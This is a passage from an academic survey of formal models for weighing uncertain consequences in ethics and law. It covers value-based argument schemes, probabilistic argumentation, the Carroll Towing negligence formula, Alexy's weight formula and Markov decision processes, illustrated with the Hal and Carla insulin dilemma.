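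The worst-case rule can give bad advice when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose Carla has a 50 per cent chance of buying insulin at once, a 45 per cent chance of buying it late after a bout of illness, and a 5 per cent chance of dying. The formula treats the remaining 50 per cent as death, so for the Hal who values her life double, taking the insulin is worth −1.1 and he should stay at home and die. If the illness lowers the value by a further 0.3, the full sum over the three outcomes is about −0.43, and he should take it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon defend the rule by arguing that people can rarely give a probability to every response. That is fair, but assuming the worst about one option doesn't lead to a cautious choice when the alternative is certain death.

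The approach works well for larger groups. Ten people with two choices each have 1,024 joint actions, but the agent needs to distinguish only the results that its own action may lead to. If acceptance depends on a majority vote, it doesn't matter who is in the majority, but the voting rule affects the probabilities. If one respondent in six would reject a fair offer and they decide independently, the chance that a panel of three accepts it is about 93 per cent under majority rule and 58 per cent if the panel must be unanimous.

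*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) compares arguments made from each possible outcome and leaves aside the separate question of whether an agent ought to maximise expected utility.

### How well does the Ultimatum Game model fit?

Atkinson and Bench-Capon compared their model with a study by Joseph Henrich and colleagues in which people in fifteen small-scale societies played the game. They used the study's descriptions of daily life to choose a set of weights for each of several societies. The Lamelara of Indonesia hunt whales in canoes that carry a dozen or more people, so generosity gets the highest weight. The Orma of Kenya trade a lot, so the respondent's contentment gets the highest weight. The Machiguenga of Peru cooperate little outside the family, so only the proposer's money counts.

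| Society | Offer the model recommends | Most common offer in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Lamelara | Equal | 50% |
| Orma | Equal | 50% |
| Machiguenga | Low | Under 25% |
| Ache (Paraguay) | Equal | 50% |
| Hadza (Tanzania), large camp | Equal if the chance of acceptance is below 0.4, otherwise low | 50% |
| Hadza, small camp | As for the large camp | 20% |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | Fair if the chance of acceptance is below 0.4, otherwise low | 40% |
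| Au (Papua New Guinea) | As for the Gnau | 30% |

Hadza hunters share meat mainly because they fear the consequences of not sharing, while Ache hunters share willingly, so the weights for the two groups differ only in generosity. Respondents rejected 80 per cent of low offers in the large Hadza camp and 31 per cent in the small one. The same weights account for what proposers did in both camps, because the chance that a low offer would be accepted was below 0.4 in the large camp and above 0.4 in the small one.

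The Gnau fit the model less well than Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest. Atkinson and Bench-Capon take the Gnau respondents' rejection of 40 per cent of offers as a reason to expect a fair offer. But that rejection rate makes the chance of acceptance 60 per cent, and the model recommends a low offer when the chance is above 40 per cent. The recommendation matches the data only if Gnau proposers expected low offers to be accepted much less often than average. They may well have expected this, but the model compares all four offers at the same chance of acceptance, although people usually make a higher offer in the hope of improving that chance.

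Another, more general reason for caution is that Atkinson and Bench-Capon chose the weights themselves, after reading the study whose results they wanted to reproduce. With six weights to set and only four possible recommendations, a good match is not hard to get. The match shows that the model can describe these societies' offers, but not that it can predict them. Atkinson and Bench-Capon call the results encouraging and say that a proper test would first establish people's values, perhaps with a questionnaire, and then predict how they play.

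### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. A player who defects is sure of at least 1, so Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Argument Schemes for Reasoning About the Actions of Others*, measure gains and losses from a baseline of 1.

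| Agent | Other player | Agent's money | Other player's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | +2 | +2 |
| Cooperates | Defects | −1 | +4 |
| Defects | Cooperates | +4 | −1 |
| Defects | Defects | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the other player cooperates and w the weight the agent gives to the other player's money, where its own money has weight 1. Each action has only two possible results, so the worst-case rule makes no difference here.

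- Cooperating is worth p(2 + 2w) + (1 − p)(4w − 1), which simplifies to 3p − 1 + 4w − 2pw.
- Defecting is worth p(4 − w).

Cooperating is better when w(4 − p) is greater than 1 + p, or in other words when

w > (1 + p) / (4 − p)

The threshold is 0.25 if the other player is certain to defect, about 0.43 if p is 0.5, and about 0.67 if the other player is certain to cooperate. An agent with w below 0.25 should therefore always defect, and an agent with w above 0.67 should always cooperate. Only between these figures does the agent need an opinion about the other player. (At one point Atkinson and Bench-Capon give 0.2 as the weight that makes defection best throughout, but their payoffs give 0.25, which they use later in the same example.)

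The threshold rises with p, which is odd because it means that at w = 0.5 the agent should cooperate with somebody who will probably defect and defect against somebody who will probably cooperate. This follows from the payoffs. By cooperating, the agent loses 1 and the other player gains 4 if the other player defects, whereas the agent loses 2 and the other player gains only 3 if the other player cooperates. An agent that counts the other player's payoff, but gives it less weight than its own, therefore has more reason to cooperate with a defector.

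Most people would find this strange, probably because the calculation leaves out two values that Atkinson and Bench-Capon include in the full model. These are guilt, which a player feels after defecting against a cooperator, and self-esteem, which suffers when a player cooperates and the other defects. If w is 0.5, adding guilt with a weight of 0.5 makes cooperating at least as good as defecting for every p. Adding self-esteem instead, with a weight of 1, makes defecting at least as good for every p. So in this game the choice of values can matter more than the probability.

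Atkinson and Bench-Capon turn such results into three argument schemes. The argument from dominance is that the action is at least as good as any alternative for every p. The argument from positive expected utility is that the action never has a negative expected utility, so it does no harm even if something else would be better. The argument from probability of cooperation is that the action is better as long as p is above or below a stated crossover point. Four critical questions apply to all three schemes: whether each value is relevant, whether a value is missing, whether any weight is too high, and whether any is too low. A fifth question, whether p is on the right side of the crossover, applies only to the argument from probability of cooperation.

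In an example debate, White recommends defecting because it always earns more. Black replies that the other player's money should count for half, in which case cooperating is better if the probability p is below 0.67. White can then dispute the weight or the probability, and progress on either makes the other easier to dispute. If they compromise on a weight of 0.35, the threshold falls to about 0.3, and Black will find it much harder to maintain that p is below it.

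This improves on the earlier critical questions, because the parties can find out how much their disagreement about the odds matters before they try to settle it. Atkinson and Bench-Capon also write that the agent no longer needs assumptions about other people's beliefs and preferences. That is true of an argument from dominance, but when there is a crossover, somebody still has to give a reason for thinking that p is on one side of it, and the natural reasons (she is family, he has cheated before) are assumptions about the other person. These assumptions are weaker than before, since they only have to place p within a range.

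### The probability that an argument is in the debate

In the work described so far, p is the probability of an event, such as Carla buying insulin. Most research on probabilistic argumentation instead assigns probabilities to arguments. *Introduction to Probabilistic Approaches to Computational Argumentation* (Hunter, 2022) describes two main ways to do this.

The constellations approach represents uncertainty about which arguments and attacks are in the debate. Polberg and Hunter (2017) explain in *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* that it is useful when one person does not know which arguments another is aware of. A lawyer preparing for a hearing is in this position.

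One of Hunter's examples has the same structure as Hal's dilemma when he has no money. Argument A is that Hal should take the insulin to save his life. Argument B is that he should leave it to protect Carla's life. A and B attack each other. Argument C, that Carla has money to replace the insulin, attacks B. Suppose that A is certain to come up, and that B and C each have a 50 per cent chance of coming up, independently. This gives four equally likely debates. The accepted arguments in each can be found by accepting those that nothing attacks, rejecting whatever they attack, and repeating both steps with the arguments that remain. Dung's theory calls the resulting set of accepted arguments the grounded extension.

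| Arguments in the debate | Probability | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.25 | A and C |
| A and C | 0.25 | A and C |
| A and B | 0.25 | None |
| A | 0.25 | A |

The probability of acceptance is 0.75 for A, 0 for B and 0.5 for C. In general, if b and c are the probabilities that B and C come up, the probability of accepting A is 1 − b(1 − c).

We can learn little from this number about what will happen to Hal or Carla. If b falls to 0.1 because hardly anybody thinks of Carla's health, the probability of accepting A rises to 0.95, although she is in just as much danger as before. That is the right answer for a lawyer predicting how a hearing will go, but it is almost no use to Hal in deciding what to do.

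The calculation also assumes that the arguments are independent. Teaching material from SIPTA (2022), a society for the study of imprecise probability, notes that researchers almost always make this assumption to get a single figure. Without it, the probability of A in this example could be anywhere from 0.5, if B only came up when C did not, to 1, if B never came up without C. Real arguments often share premises, so they tend to hold or fail together. *Expressivity Results for Structured Argumentation Frameworks with Uncertain Rules and Premises* (2025) addresses the source of this problem by placing the uncertainty in the premises and rules from which people build arguments, so that a missing premise removes every argument that needs it.

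### The probability that an argument is right

In the epistemic approach, everyone knows which arguments are in the debate but is uncertain how much to believe each one. Hunter and Thimm (2014), in *Probabilistic Argumentation with Epistemic Extensions and Incomplete Information*, define the probability of an argument as the degree of belief that its premises are true and that its conclusion follows from them. A person accepts an argument if its probability is above 0.5.

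Hunter gives the example of a picnic in a hay field. One friend argues that John will have an unpleasant time because he has hay fever. Another argues that John will be fine because he has taken a homeopathic medicine. Both arguments are certainly in the debate, but someone who thinks homeopathic medicine is just water might give the first a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.

Under the usual rule, if a person gives an argument a probability above 0.5, they must give any argument it attacks a probability of 0.5 or less. So if Hal gives a probability of 0.9 to the argument that Carla has money (C), he can't give 0.8 to the argument that he should leave the insulin to protect her life (B). But the rule doesn't require him to accept the argument for taking it (A). If B has a probability of 0.1 and C has 0.9, the rule allows A to have a probability of 0.3 as well as 0.9.

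The probability that an argument is right comes closer to what Hal needs, but it can still differ from the probability of the claim. A claim may be true even though a particular argument for it is bad, as when John enjoys the picnic because it rains and there is no pollen. An argument whose claim is about a chance can also be almost certainly right. Hal might be 95 per cent confident in the reasoning behind the conclusion that taking the insulin gives Carla a 5 per cent risk of death.

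In *Syntactic reasoning with conditional probabilities in deductive argumentation*, Hunter and Potyka (2023) keep these apart by building arguments from conditional probabilities, which medical studies often report. In an example from Hunter's introduction, 10 per cent of people have a disease, 20 per cent test positive, and 99 per cent of those with the disease test positive. A patient who tests positive then has a 49.5 per cent chance of having the disease (0.99 × 0.1 ÷ 0.2). If treatment cures 83 per cent of patients with the disease, the chance that this patient has it and recovers under treatment is about 41 per cent. An argument can also attack another that uses a different figure. For example, an argument based on a study with a 24 per cent cure rate can attack one based on a study with a 91 per cent cure rate.

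Of the methods that attach numbers to arguments, this is the most useful for choosing an action, because the claim is about the consequence. It isn't enough to choose an action by itself, though, because somebody still has to say how much a recovery is worth compared with the side effects. The weights in the 2018 model express that comparison.

### From rankings to numbers

Legal applications of these ideas have mostly concerned evidence. Bart Verheij, a researcher in artificial intelligence and law, has been looking for a method that works with or without numbers. The usual tool for calculating with evidence is the Bayesian network, a diagram of events with a table of probabilities for each. Verheij and his colleagues found that these networks need far more numbers than a court normally has.

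Verheij (2017), in *Proof with and without probabilities*, starts from a list of cases, meaning descriptions of how things might be, no two of which can be true together. A ranking puts the cases in order, with ties allowed. An argument from a premise to a conclusion can then be good in three ways:

- It is coherent if the premise and the conclusion are both true in at least one case.
- It is presumptively valid if the conclusion is true in a top-ranked case among those in which the premise is true.
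- It is conclusive if it is coherent and the conclusion is true in every case in which the premise is true.

Suppose a witness testifies that a suspect was at the scene of a crime. In one case the witness is right, and in the other the witness is mistaken and the suspect may have been anywhere. If the first case ranks higher because witnesses are usually right, the testimony gives a presumptively valid argument that the suspect was there. The argument fails if the court learns that the witness was mistaken.

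Verheij proves that numbers can represent any such ranking. Each case gets a positive number, larger for higher-ranked cases and equal for ties, and dividing each number by the total gives values that behave like probabilities. If the two cases about the witness get 4 and 1, their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The strength of the argument is the conditional probability of its conclusion given its premise, which here is 0.8. An argument is coherent if its premise and conclusion have a joint probability above zero, and conclusive if its strength is exactly 1. Verheij has also applied the method to the Simonshaven case, a Dutch homicide prosecution.

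The proof shows only that suitable numbers exist. The numbers 100 and 1 would represent the same ranking as 4 and 1, but would make the argument from the testimony almost certain. A court that knows only the ranking can't tell which numbers are right.

*Formalizing value-guided argumentation for ethical systems design* (Verheij, 2016) applies the same method to ethical choices. In its example, a driver can maximise speed, maximise safety or stay at home. If the driver ranks the fast journey above the safe one, "maximise speed" follows presumptively from the decision to drive. If the two are tied, each follows separately, but the conclusion that the driver should do both does not. The method handles this tie between values neatly and without numbers.

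The ranking showed which case was more likely in the witness example, but in the driver example it shows which is better. This causes no problem as long as the driver controls everything that distinguishes the cases, but Hal does not control everything that distinguishes his. Suppose he has three cases: he takes the insulin and both live, he takes it and Carla dies, or he leaves it and dies himself. If he ranks them by value, the first is at the top, and "both will live" follows presumptively from "Hal takes the insulin", which is wishful thinking. If he ranks them by likelihood, the prediction is sound, but the ranking no longer shows what he should want. He needs separate rankings for value and likelihood, and some way of combining them. The 2018 model has the two rankings and a way to combine them, since it keeps p separate from the weights.

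*Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025) attaches weights to arguments that rest on explicit assumptions. *Accounting for Context* (2026) uses a formula with the same form as expected utility, but its probabilities are credences, or degrees of belief, in moral theories. In one example, a system called FROBO must choose between two rooms. The left room scores 1 and the right room 0 under utilitarianism, while they score 0 and 3 under a theory based on duties. The credences depend on the context and differ between the rooms. For the left room they are 0.2 in utilitarianism and 0.8 in the duty-based theory, and for the right room they are 0.6 and 0.4. The left room's total is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 and the right room's is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so FROBO chooses the right room. Hal could use this formula if he were torn between Coleman's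 and Christie's views on compensation, but it would not help him judge whether Carla will buy more insulin in time.

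## How does the law itself weigh uncertain effects?

Atkinson and Bench-Capon's 2018 model multiplies the worth of a result by its probability. The Second Circuit, an American federal appeals court, set out a similar calculation in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). German constitutional law has a more elaborate method, which grades the reliability of predictions without assigning them probabilities. Computational models of legal reasoning have borrowed from the German method but have mostly left out its treatment of uncertainty.

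### The negligence formula

In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour and five other barges tied up outside her. Two men from a tug checked her lines carelessly, and soon afterwards all six barges drifted away. The *Anna C* hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near the barge's bottom, and she sank. Two tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking. The bargee, who was supposed to look after her, had gone ashore the previous afternoon. The court had to decide whether her owner was partly to blame for leaving her unattended.

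Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on three things: the probability P that the barge will break away, the size L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. An owner who omits the precaution is liable if

B < P × L

Suppose a precaution costs 100 and the accident would cost 10,000. The owner must take the precaution if P is above 100 ÷ 10,000, or 1 per cent. At 2 per cent the expected loss is 200, more than the precaution costs, and at half a per cent it is 50. A court only has to decide whether P is above or below 1 per cent, so it doesn't need to know P exactly.

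The Second Circuit put no numbers into its formula. It reasoned that the danger is greater in a storm or a crowded harbour, that wartime traffic was heavy and January days short, and that men in a hurry might do careless work. It also accepted that a bargee has to go ashore sometimes. The court concluded that the owner should have had somebody aboard during daylight working hours, and it left open whether the same applied at night. The owner therefore bore a third of the losses from the sinking, but none of the losses from the collision, because the men from the tug would have ignored a bargee's protests about the lines.

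This division of the losses points to a gap in the formula, which compares B with P × L as if the precaution would remove the risk. If having a bargee aboard only reduced the probability from 2 per cent to 1.5 per cent, it would save 50 on average, so it would not be worth 100. The formula also uses a single L, although accidents vary in severity. For example, if there is a 2 per cent chance of a repair bill of 1,000 and a 0.2 per cent chance of a sinking that costs 50,000, the expected loss is 20 + 100 = 120. Both gaps are easy to fill without changing the basic idea.

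A bigger problem is that the formula needs a common unit. Barges and flour have prices. But suppose Hal has taken the insulin, he and Carla both have money, and he could pay her at once so that she doesn't delay buying more. His burden is a sum of money and her possible loss is her life, so he can't use the formula until somebody puts a price on her life. Constitutional courts often have to compare goods this different.

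### Alexy's weight formula

Many constitutional courts use a proportionality test to decide whether a law may restrict a right. The law must be suitable and necessary for its purpose, and the good it does must justify the restriction. *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* (Alexy, 2014) gives German examples of the first two requirements. The Federal Constitutional Court struck down a shooting test for falconers because it did nothing to promote proper falconry. The court also struck down a ban on puffed-rice sweets that buyers might mistake for chocolate, because a label would have protected buyers equally well.

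For the third requirement, the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy devised the weight formula. Alexy (2003), in *On Balancing and Subsumption*, gives the complete version:

W(i,j) = (I_i × W_i × R_i) ÷ (I_j × W_j × R_j)

Here i is the right that the law restricts, and j is the right or public good that the law protects.

| Factor | What it measures | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| I, intensity | For i, how badly the law interferes with it; for j, how badly it would suffer without the law | Light 1, moderate 2, serious 4 |
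| W, abstract weight | How important the right or good is, apart from this case | Light 1, moderate 2, serious 4 |
| R, reliability | How well supported the factual assumptions about the law's effects are | Reliable 1, plausible ½, not evidently false ¼ |

If the result is above 1, the restricted right takes precedence and the law is unconstitutional. If it is below 1, the law is constitutional. A result of exactly 1 is a stalemate, so the legislature may decide either way. When the two abstract weights are equal, they cancel out.

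One of Alexy's examples involves the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A regional court awarded him 12,000 marks in damages. The Constitutional Court considered the award a serious interference (4) with free expression. The first insult was one of a series of silly jokes about several people, so it did moderate harm (2) at most. This gives 4 ÷ 2 = 2, and the magazine did not have to pay damages for it. The second insult did serious harm (4), which gives 4 ÷ 4 = 1, and the court let the damages for it stand.

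The reliability factor expresses what Alexy calls the second law of balancing: the more heavily an interference with a right weighs, the more certain its factual basis must be. He illustrates it with the Constitutional Court's decision to uphold the ban on cannabis. The ban certainly restricted people's liberty, but the court found the legislature's belief that it was necessary to protect public health only "maintainable", the middle grade of reliability. Even if the threat to health was serious, the health side of the formula comes to only 4 × ½ = 2. Alexy infers that the court must have regarded the restriction of liberty as moderate at most, since a serious one would have given 4 ÷ 2 = 2 and made the ban unconstitutional.

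A certain but lighter interference can therefore outweigh a serious harm that is only weakly supported by evidence. Suppose a town council closes a street market because fumes from the stalls may cause a serious disease. The closure is certain to interfere moderately with the traders' freedom to work. If the abstract weights are equal, the result depends on how strong the evidence is that the fumes cause the disease.

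| Evidence that the fumes cause the disease | Traders' side | Health side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not evidently false | 2 × 1 = 2 | 4 × ¼ = 1 | 2: the closure is unconstitutional |
| Plausible | 2 × 1 = 2 | 4 × ½ = 2 | 1: the council may choose |
| Reliable | 2 × 1 = 2 | 4 × 1 = 4 | ½: the closure stands |

The formula can also assess a law that would allow Hal to take Carla's insulin. Their lives have equal abstract weight, and death is serious (4) for either of them. Hal is certain (1) to die without the insulin. If Carla has money, it is perhaps plausible (½) that she will fail to replace the insulin in time, so the result is (4 × ½) ÷ (4 × 1) = ½ and the law stands. If she has no money, her death is also certain and the result is 1. The legislature may then either allow or forbid Hal to take the insulin, whereas under Atkinson and Bench-Capon's analysis he should not take it if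 the two lives rank equally.

Hand's P measures how likely a harm is, while Alexy's R measures how good the evidence is, and a full account of uncertain effects needs both. Suppose doctors have excellent evidence that a vaccine makes one person in 10,000 seriously ill. That assumption is reliable, so R is 1, and Alexy's formula has no separate place for the figure of one in 10,000. A court could allow for the low probability only by calling the interference light. If nobody had studied the vaccine, R might be ¼ even if the true risk were much higher.

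### Are the numbers arbitrary?

*Limited Review in Balancing Fundamental Rights* describes two main groups of critics of balancing. One group argues that balancing isn't a rational method and so deprives rights of their force, and the other argues that it takes decisions away from parliaments. Alexy answers the second group with the stalemate rule, which leaves the legislature free to decide when neither side outweighs the other. The Spanish-language article *Una vez más* objects that this rule is not enough. It argues that the two laws of balancing only limit discretion, and that the weight formula wrongly turns them into rules about which side to prefer.

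The first group includes the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote that there are no rational standards for weighing, so judges do it arbitrarily or by habit. Alexy replies that each number stands for a statement, such as "the interference with the freedom of expression is serious", which somebody has to support with arguments. He answers the objection that free speech and personal dignity have no common measure by saying that judges compare how important each is for the constitution. *On Apples and Oranges* finds this convincing, but asks how judges can tell this importance from their own preferences.

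These replies work well when only the intensities differ. Any three rising numbers would then lead to the same verdict, because all that matters is which interference is worse. Once the formula includes reliability, the spacing between the numbers matters too. If the three grades of intensity counted 1, 2 and 3 instead of 1, 2 and 4, the health side of the cannabis case could reach at most 3 × ½ = 1.5. The court could then have upheld the ban only if it thought that criminal prohibition was a light interference with liberty, which is hard to believe. Alexy prefers numbers that double because he thinks the force of a right grows faster than the intensity of the interference, but this supports widening gaps, not doubling in particular.

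A finer scale can reverse a verdict. Alexy also describes a nine-step scale, which divides each grade into three and runs from 1 to 256. In his example of life imprisonment for throwing a cigar stub into the street, the sentence counts 256 and the reason for imposing it counts 1. An interference in the middle of the moderate range counts 16, and one in the middle of the serious range counts 128. If the evidence about the market fumes is not evidently false, the result is 16 ÷ (128 × ¼) = ½, instead of 2 on the three-step scale, and the closure stands. Alexy says that the reliability scale can be refined as well, but he gives no numbers. The formula is a useful list of what a judge should consider, but its verdict can't be trusted in a close case with uncertain effects.

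### Serious harm and weak evidence

A second objection is that the formula gives too little weight to serious but unproven harms. On the three-step scale, a catastrophe counts four times as much as a light harm, but weak evidence divides that weight by four. With equal abstract weights, a weakly supported catastrophe therefore counts no more than a certain but light interference. Hand's formula has no such ceiling, so a precaution is worth taking even when P is tiny if L is large enough.

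The best reply is that without a discount, a government could justify almost any restriction by imagining a disaster. The discount is also less severe than it looks. When the evidence is plausible, a legislature may impose a moderate restriction to prevent a serious harm, as in the cannabis case. A higher abstract weight can also make up for weak evidence. If health had an abstract weight of 4 and the freedom to work had a weight of 1, closing the market would be justified even on the weakest evidence.

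This reply supports discounting the government's side of the formula, but Alexy discounts both sides. Suppose a city installs a surveillance system that may seriously harm privacy, but nobody has studied the effect. The threat to privacy then counts 4 × ¼ = 1. If the system is certain to improve security slightly, the result is a stalemate and the city may keep it. A study that confirmed the harm would raise the result to 4, so the city benefits from not commissioning one. Discounting the threat to privacy also seems to conflict with the second law of balancing, which requires better evidence from those who interfere with a right, not from those who defend it. A court could avoid the problem by discounting only the government's side or by requiring the government to investigate.

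### Why standards of proof don't settle the matter

Standards of proof, such as "more likely than not" in civil cases, suit facts about the past. In *Carroll Towing*, one such fact was the bargee's absence from the barge. He invented a story to explain it, and the Second Circuit treated this false story as evidence that he had no excuse.

The danger to the barge was a prediction, like the lawsuits that Tompkins feared in *Pierson*. If the law required precautions only when harm was more likely than not, barge owners would hardly ever have had to take them, because an unattended barge is rarely that likely to break away. A court can sensibly ask whether it is more likely than not that the risk was above 1 per cent, but the standard of proof only determines how sure the court must be about the size of the risk. The 1 per cent limit on acceptable risk comes from weighing the burden of precautions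 against the possible loss.

In *The Logic of Proportionality*, Sartor discusses the more radical view of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who thought the law should judge an action by conditions that already exist, because a law that depends on future consequences cannot give people certainty. Sartor thinks the law can assess consequences and still limit the uncertainty. For example, a court can leave a mistaken decision in force until somebody reviews it, overturn only decisions that are unreasonably bad, and judge decisions by what was known when they were made. These rules are sensible for reviewing decisions, but they are less helpful to an official who has to make one.

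The German Constitutional Court has something closer to a standard of proof for predictions. It distinguishes three levels of review, from a thorough examination of the legislature's assumptions down to a check that they are not evidently wrong. Alexy bases the three grades of reliability on these levels. How closely the court checks a forecast depends partly on how much it should defer to an elected parliament, so we can't infer how likely a forecast is to come true from the court's accepting it as "maintainable".

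### What the formal models have taken up

Sartor (2018), in *A quantitative approach to proportionality*, turns the comparison of values into a calculation. He starts from the observation that people, like many animals, can compare and combine rough quantities without using numerals. A judge can therefore think of one loss of privacy as about twice as bad as another without measuring either. The model has four steps for each value:

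1. Compare how fully the value would be realised if the legislature acted and if it did nothing.
2. Work out the resulting gain or loss in utility, meaning the amount of good that the value provides.
3. Express this as a share of the most utility that the value could reasonably provide.
4. Multiply the share by the weight of the value.

The merit of the action is the sum of its weighted effects on all the values. To take one of Sartor's examples with invented numbers, suppose a ban on a polluting substance improves health by 0.1 of the maximum and reduces productivity by 0.2. If health has weight 3 and productivity weight 1, the ban's merit is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so the legislature should adopt it.

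The model does not represent uncertain effects. For simplicity, Sartor assumes that each action has only one outcome, and he notes that the framework would otherwise need probabilities. When he restates the weight formula in his own terms, he uses the version without the reliability factor. This simplification matters because, if there is a 50 per cent chance that the substance is harmless, the expected benefit to health falls to 0.15 and the ban is worth −0.05.

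Adding probabilities would also make Sartor's model averse to risk, a consequence he does not discuss. He assumes that each further increase in a value does less good than the last, so losing some privacy does more harm than gaining the same amount does good. An even chance of gaining or losing that amount would then count as a net loss, even without a special rule for caution.

*Doing Justice to Rights and Values* (Sartor, 2010) extends an earlier version of the model to cover reasonableness and deference to other institutions. This gives a legislature some room for error but does not measure how likely an effect is.

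Other models of value balancing also take the effects as given. In *Argument Schemes for Reasoning with Legal Cases Using Values*, Bench-Capon, Prakken and colleagues infer from past decisions which values courts prefer, and consider letting a fact promote a value either ordinarily or weakly. A weak effect might be small or unlikely, and the scheme does not distinguish the two. Juliano Maranhão and colleagues have modelled how judgements about the balance of values constrain later ones and change over time, also without assigning probabilities to an action's effects.

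Matthias Grabmair and Kevin Ashley worked on arguments in which a court justifies its decision by judging that the good effects on the relevant values outweigh the bad. Grabmair's program VJAP uses such arguments to predict the outcomes of trade secrets cases, and it calculates how much confidence to place in them. The uncertainty here is about which side will win. A program could assign high confidence to a ruling for the owner of a secret without estimating whether the ruling will encourage invention.

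### Risks to fundamental rights

Under the European Union's AI Act, some organisations, including public bodies, must assess a high-risk AI system's specific risks of harm to the people it may affect before they use it. In *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights*, Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues (2025) propose assessing such risks with a model adapted from climate change research, in which the size of a risk depends on its likelihood and severity. For software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, for instance, poor training data makes harm more likely, and good safeguards make it less likely. Assessors then weigh the risk against the system's benefits.

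Ferrigno and colleagues drop likelihood from their logical model. They describe a set of scenarios in which people might use the system, and record which rights each scenario promotes or demotes and how the rights rank in that scenario. In one example, a developer trains a system on patients' data without their consent during a lethal pandemic. Privacy ranks first and public health second, but because the scenario demotes privacy, the assessor moves down the ranking and adopts public health.

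Each set of scenarios then gets a total score. If a scenario ranks y rights, the right in place x adds y ÷ x to the total when the assessor adopts it and subtracts y ÷ x when the scenario demotes it. In the pandemic scenario, public health adds 2 ÷ 2 = 1 and privacy subtracts 2 ÷ 1 = 2, so the scenario contributes −1. To minimise legal risk, the developer should design the system for the set with the highest total. The score ignores how likely a scenario is, so the pandemic contributes −1 whether people expect it this year or once in a century.

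Ferrigno and colleagues present this as a foundation and leave a complete formal model for later. The scores come only from places in a ranking, so counting the first of two rights as exactly twice as important as the second is a choice, like Alexy's doubling. If each scenario's score were multiplied by its likelihood, an obvious next step, that choice could determine which system the developer should build.

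## Is it enough to maximise expected value?

Unlike Sartor or Ferrigno and colleagues, researchers in automated planning, who build programs that choose sequences of actions, include likelihood in their models from the start. They typically use a Markov decision process, a transition system that gives the probability of each possible next state after an action, and choose whatever has the highest expected utility.

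### From one next state to several

A Markov decision process replaces the Liverpool model's single next state, τ(q, j), with T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. A reward function, R(s, a, s′), gives each step a number for how good or bad it is. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, not on earlier events.

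The basic model has one decision-maker and represents other people's behaviour through probabilities, as *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) does. This is simpler than working with joint actions, but the model no longer includes Carla's reasons for acting, so nobody can argue about them.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state at each time. Its value in a state is the expected total of the rewards from then on. The best achievable value, V*, satisfies the Bellman equation:

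V*(s) = max over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′)]

The sum runs over the possible next states. A state is worth as much as the best action available there, and an action is worth the probability-weighted average of its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards. If γ is 0.9, a death that would count as 10 now counts as 9 in the next period. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, point out that the choice of γ has ethical implications, such as how much priority the present has over the future.

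Kolker and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, apply the model to Hal, who has two hours. In each hour he can wait or take Carla's insulin. If he waits, he dies within the hour with probability 0.6. If he takes it, there are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome of taking the insulin | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both live | 0.6 | 0 |
| Only Hal dies | 0.15 | −10 |
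| Only Carla dies | 0.15 | −10 |
| Both die | 0.1 | −20 |

The calculation works backwards from the last hour, without discounting. Suppose Hal has waited and is still alive.

- Taking the insulin is worth 0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5.
- Waiting again is worth 0.6 × (−10) = −6.

Hal should therefore take it in the second hour, so being alive at the start of that hour is worth −5. In the first hour, taking it is also worth −5, while waiting is worth 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × (−5) = −8, so he should take it at once. Waiting throughout would be worth 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × (−6) = −8.4.

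| Policy | Chance that Hal dies | Chance that Carla dies | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take it now | 0.25 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Wait an hour, then take it | 0.70 | 0.10 | −8 |
| Wait throughout | 0.84 | 0 | −8.4 |

The advice does not depend much on the exact risk of waiting. If the other figures stay the same, taking the insulin at once is best as long as the hourly risk is above about 29 per cent. But the advice changes if some of the four outcomes are not counted. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's worst-case formula would treat the remaining 40 per cent as the death of both people. In the second hour, taking the insulin would then be worth −8 and waiting −6, so waiting would be the better choice.

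If Hal could not estimate the probabilities at all, he would need a rule that doesn't use them. But many objections to expected utility apply even when everybody agrees on the probabilities.

### Can one scale measure everything?

Kolker and colleagues acknowledge that if a death counts −10 and an injury −1, ten injuries are as bad as one death. The scale also implies that a person should accept up to a 10 per cent chance of dying to avoid one certain injury, which almost nobody would do.

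A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, can reply that the method is fine but the numbers are wrong. Ecoffet and Lehman cite the standard theorem that if a person's preferences between risky options satisfy a set of rationality conditions, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, then a utility function can represent them. The numbers represent which risks the person would accept, and need not measure anything that deaths and injuries have in common. If the largest risk of death someone would accept to avoid an injury is one in 10,000, and death is assigned −10, then the injury is assigned −0.001.

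The continuity axiom rules out the view that no number of injuries could be as bad as a death. Someone who held that view consistently would refuse even the smallest risk of death to avoid an injury. Since people drive to the doctor with minor injuries, hardly anybody holds it in practice. This is a good reply for one person's choices, but a programmer would still have to decide whose preferences to use when Hal and Carla would accept different risks.

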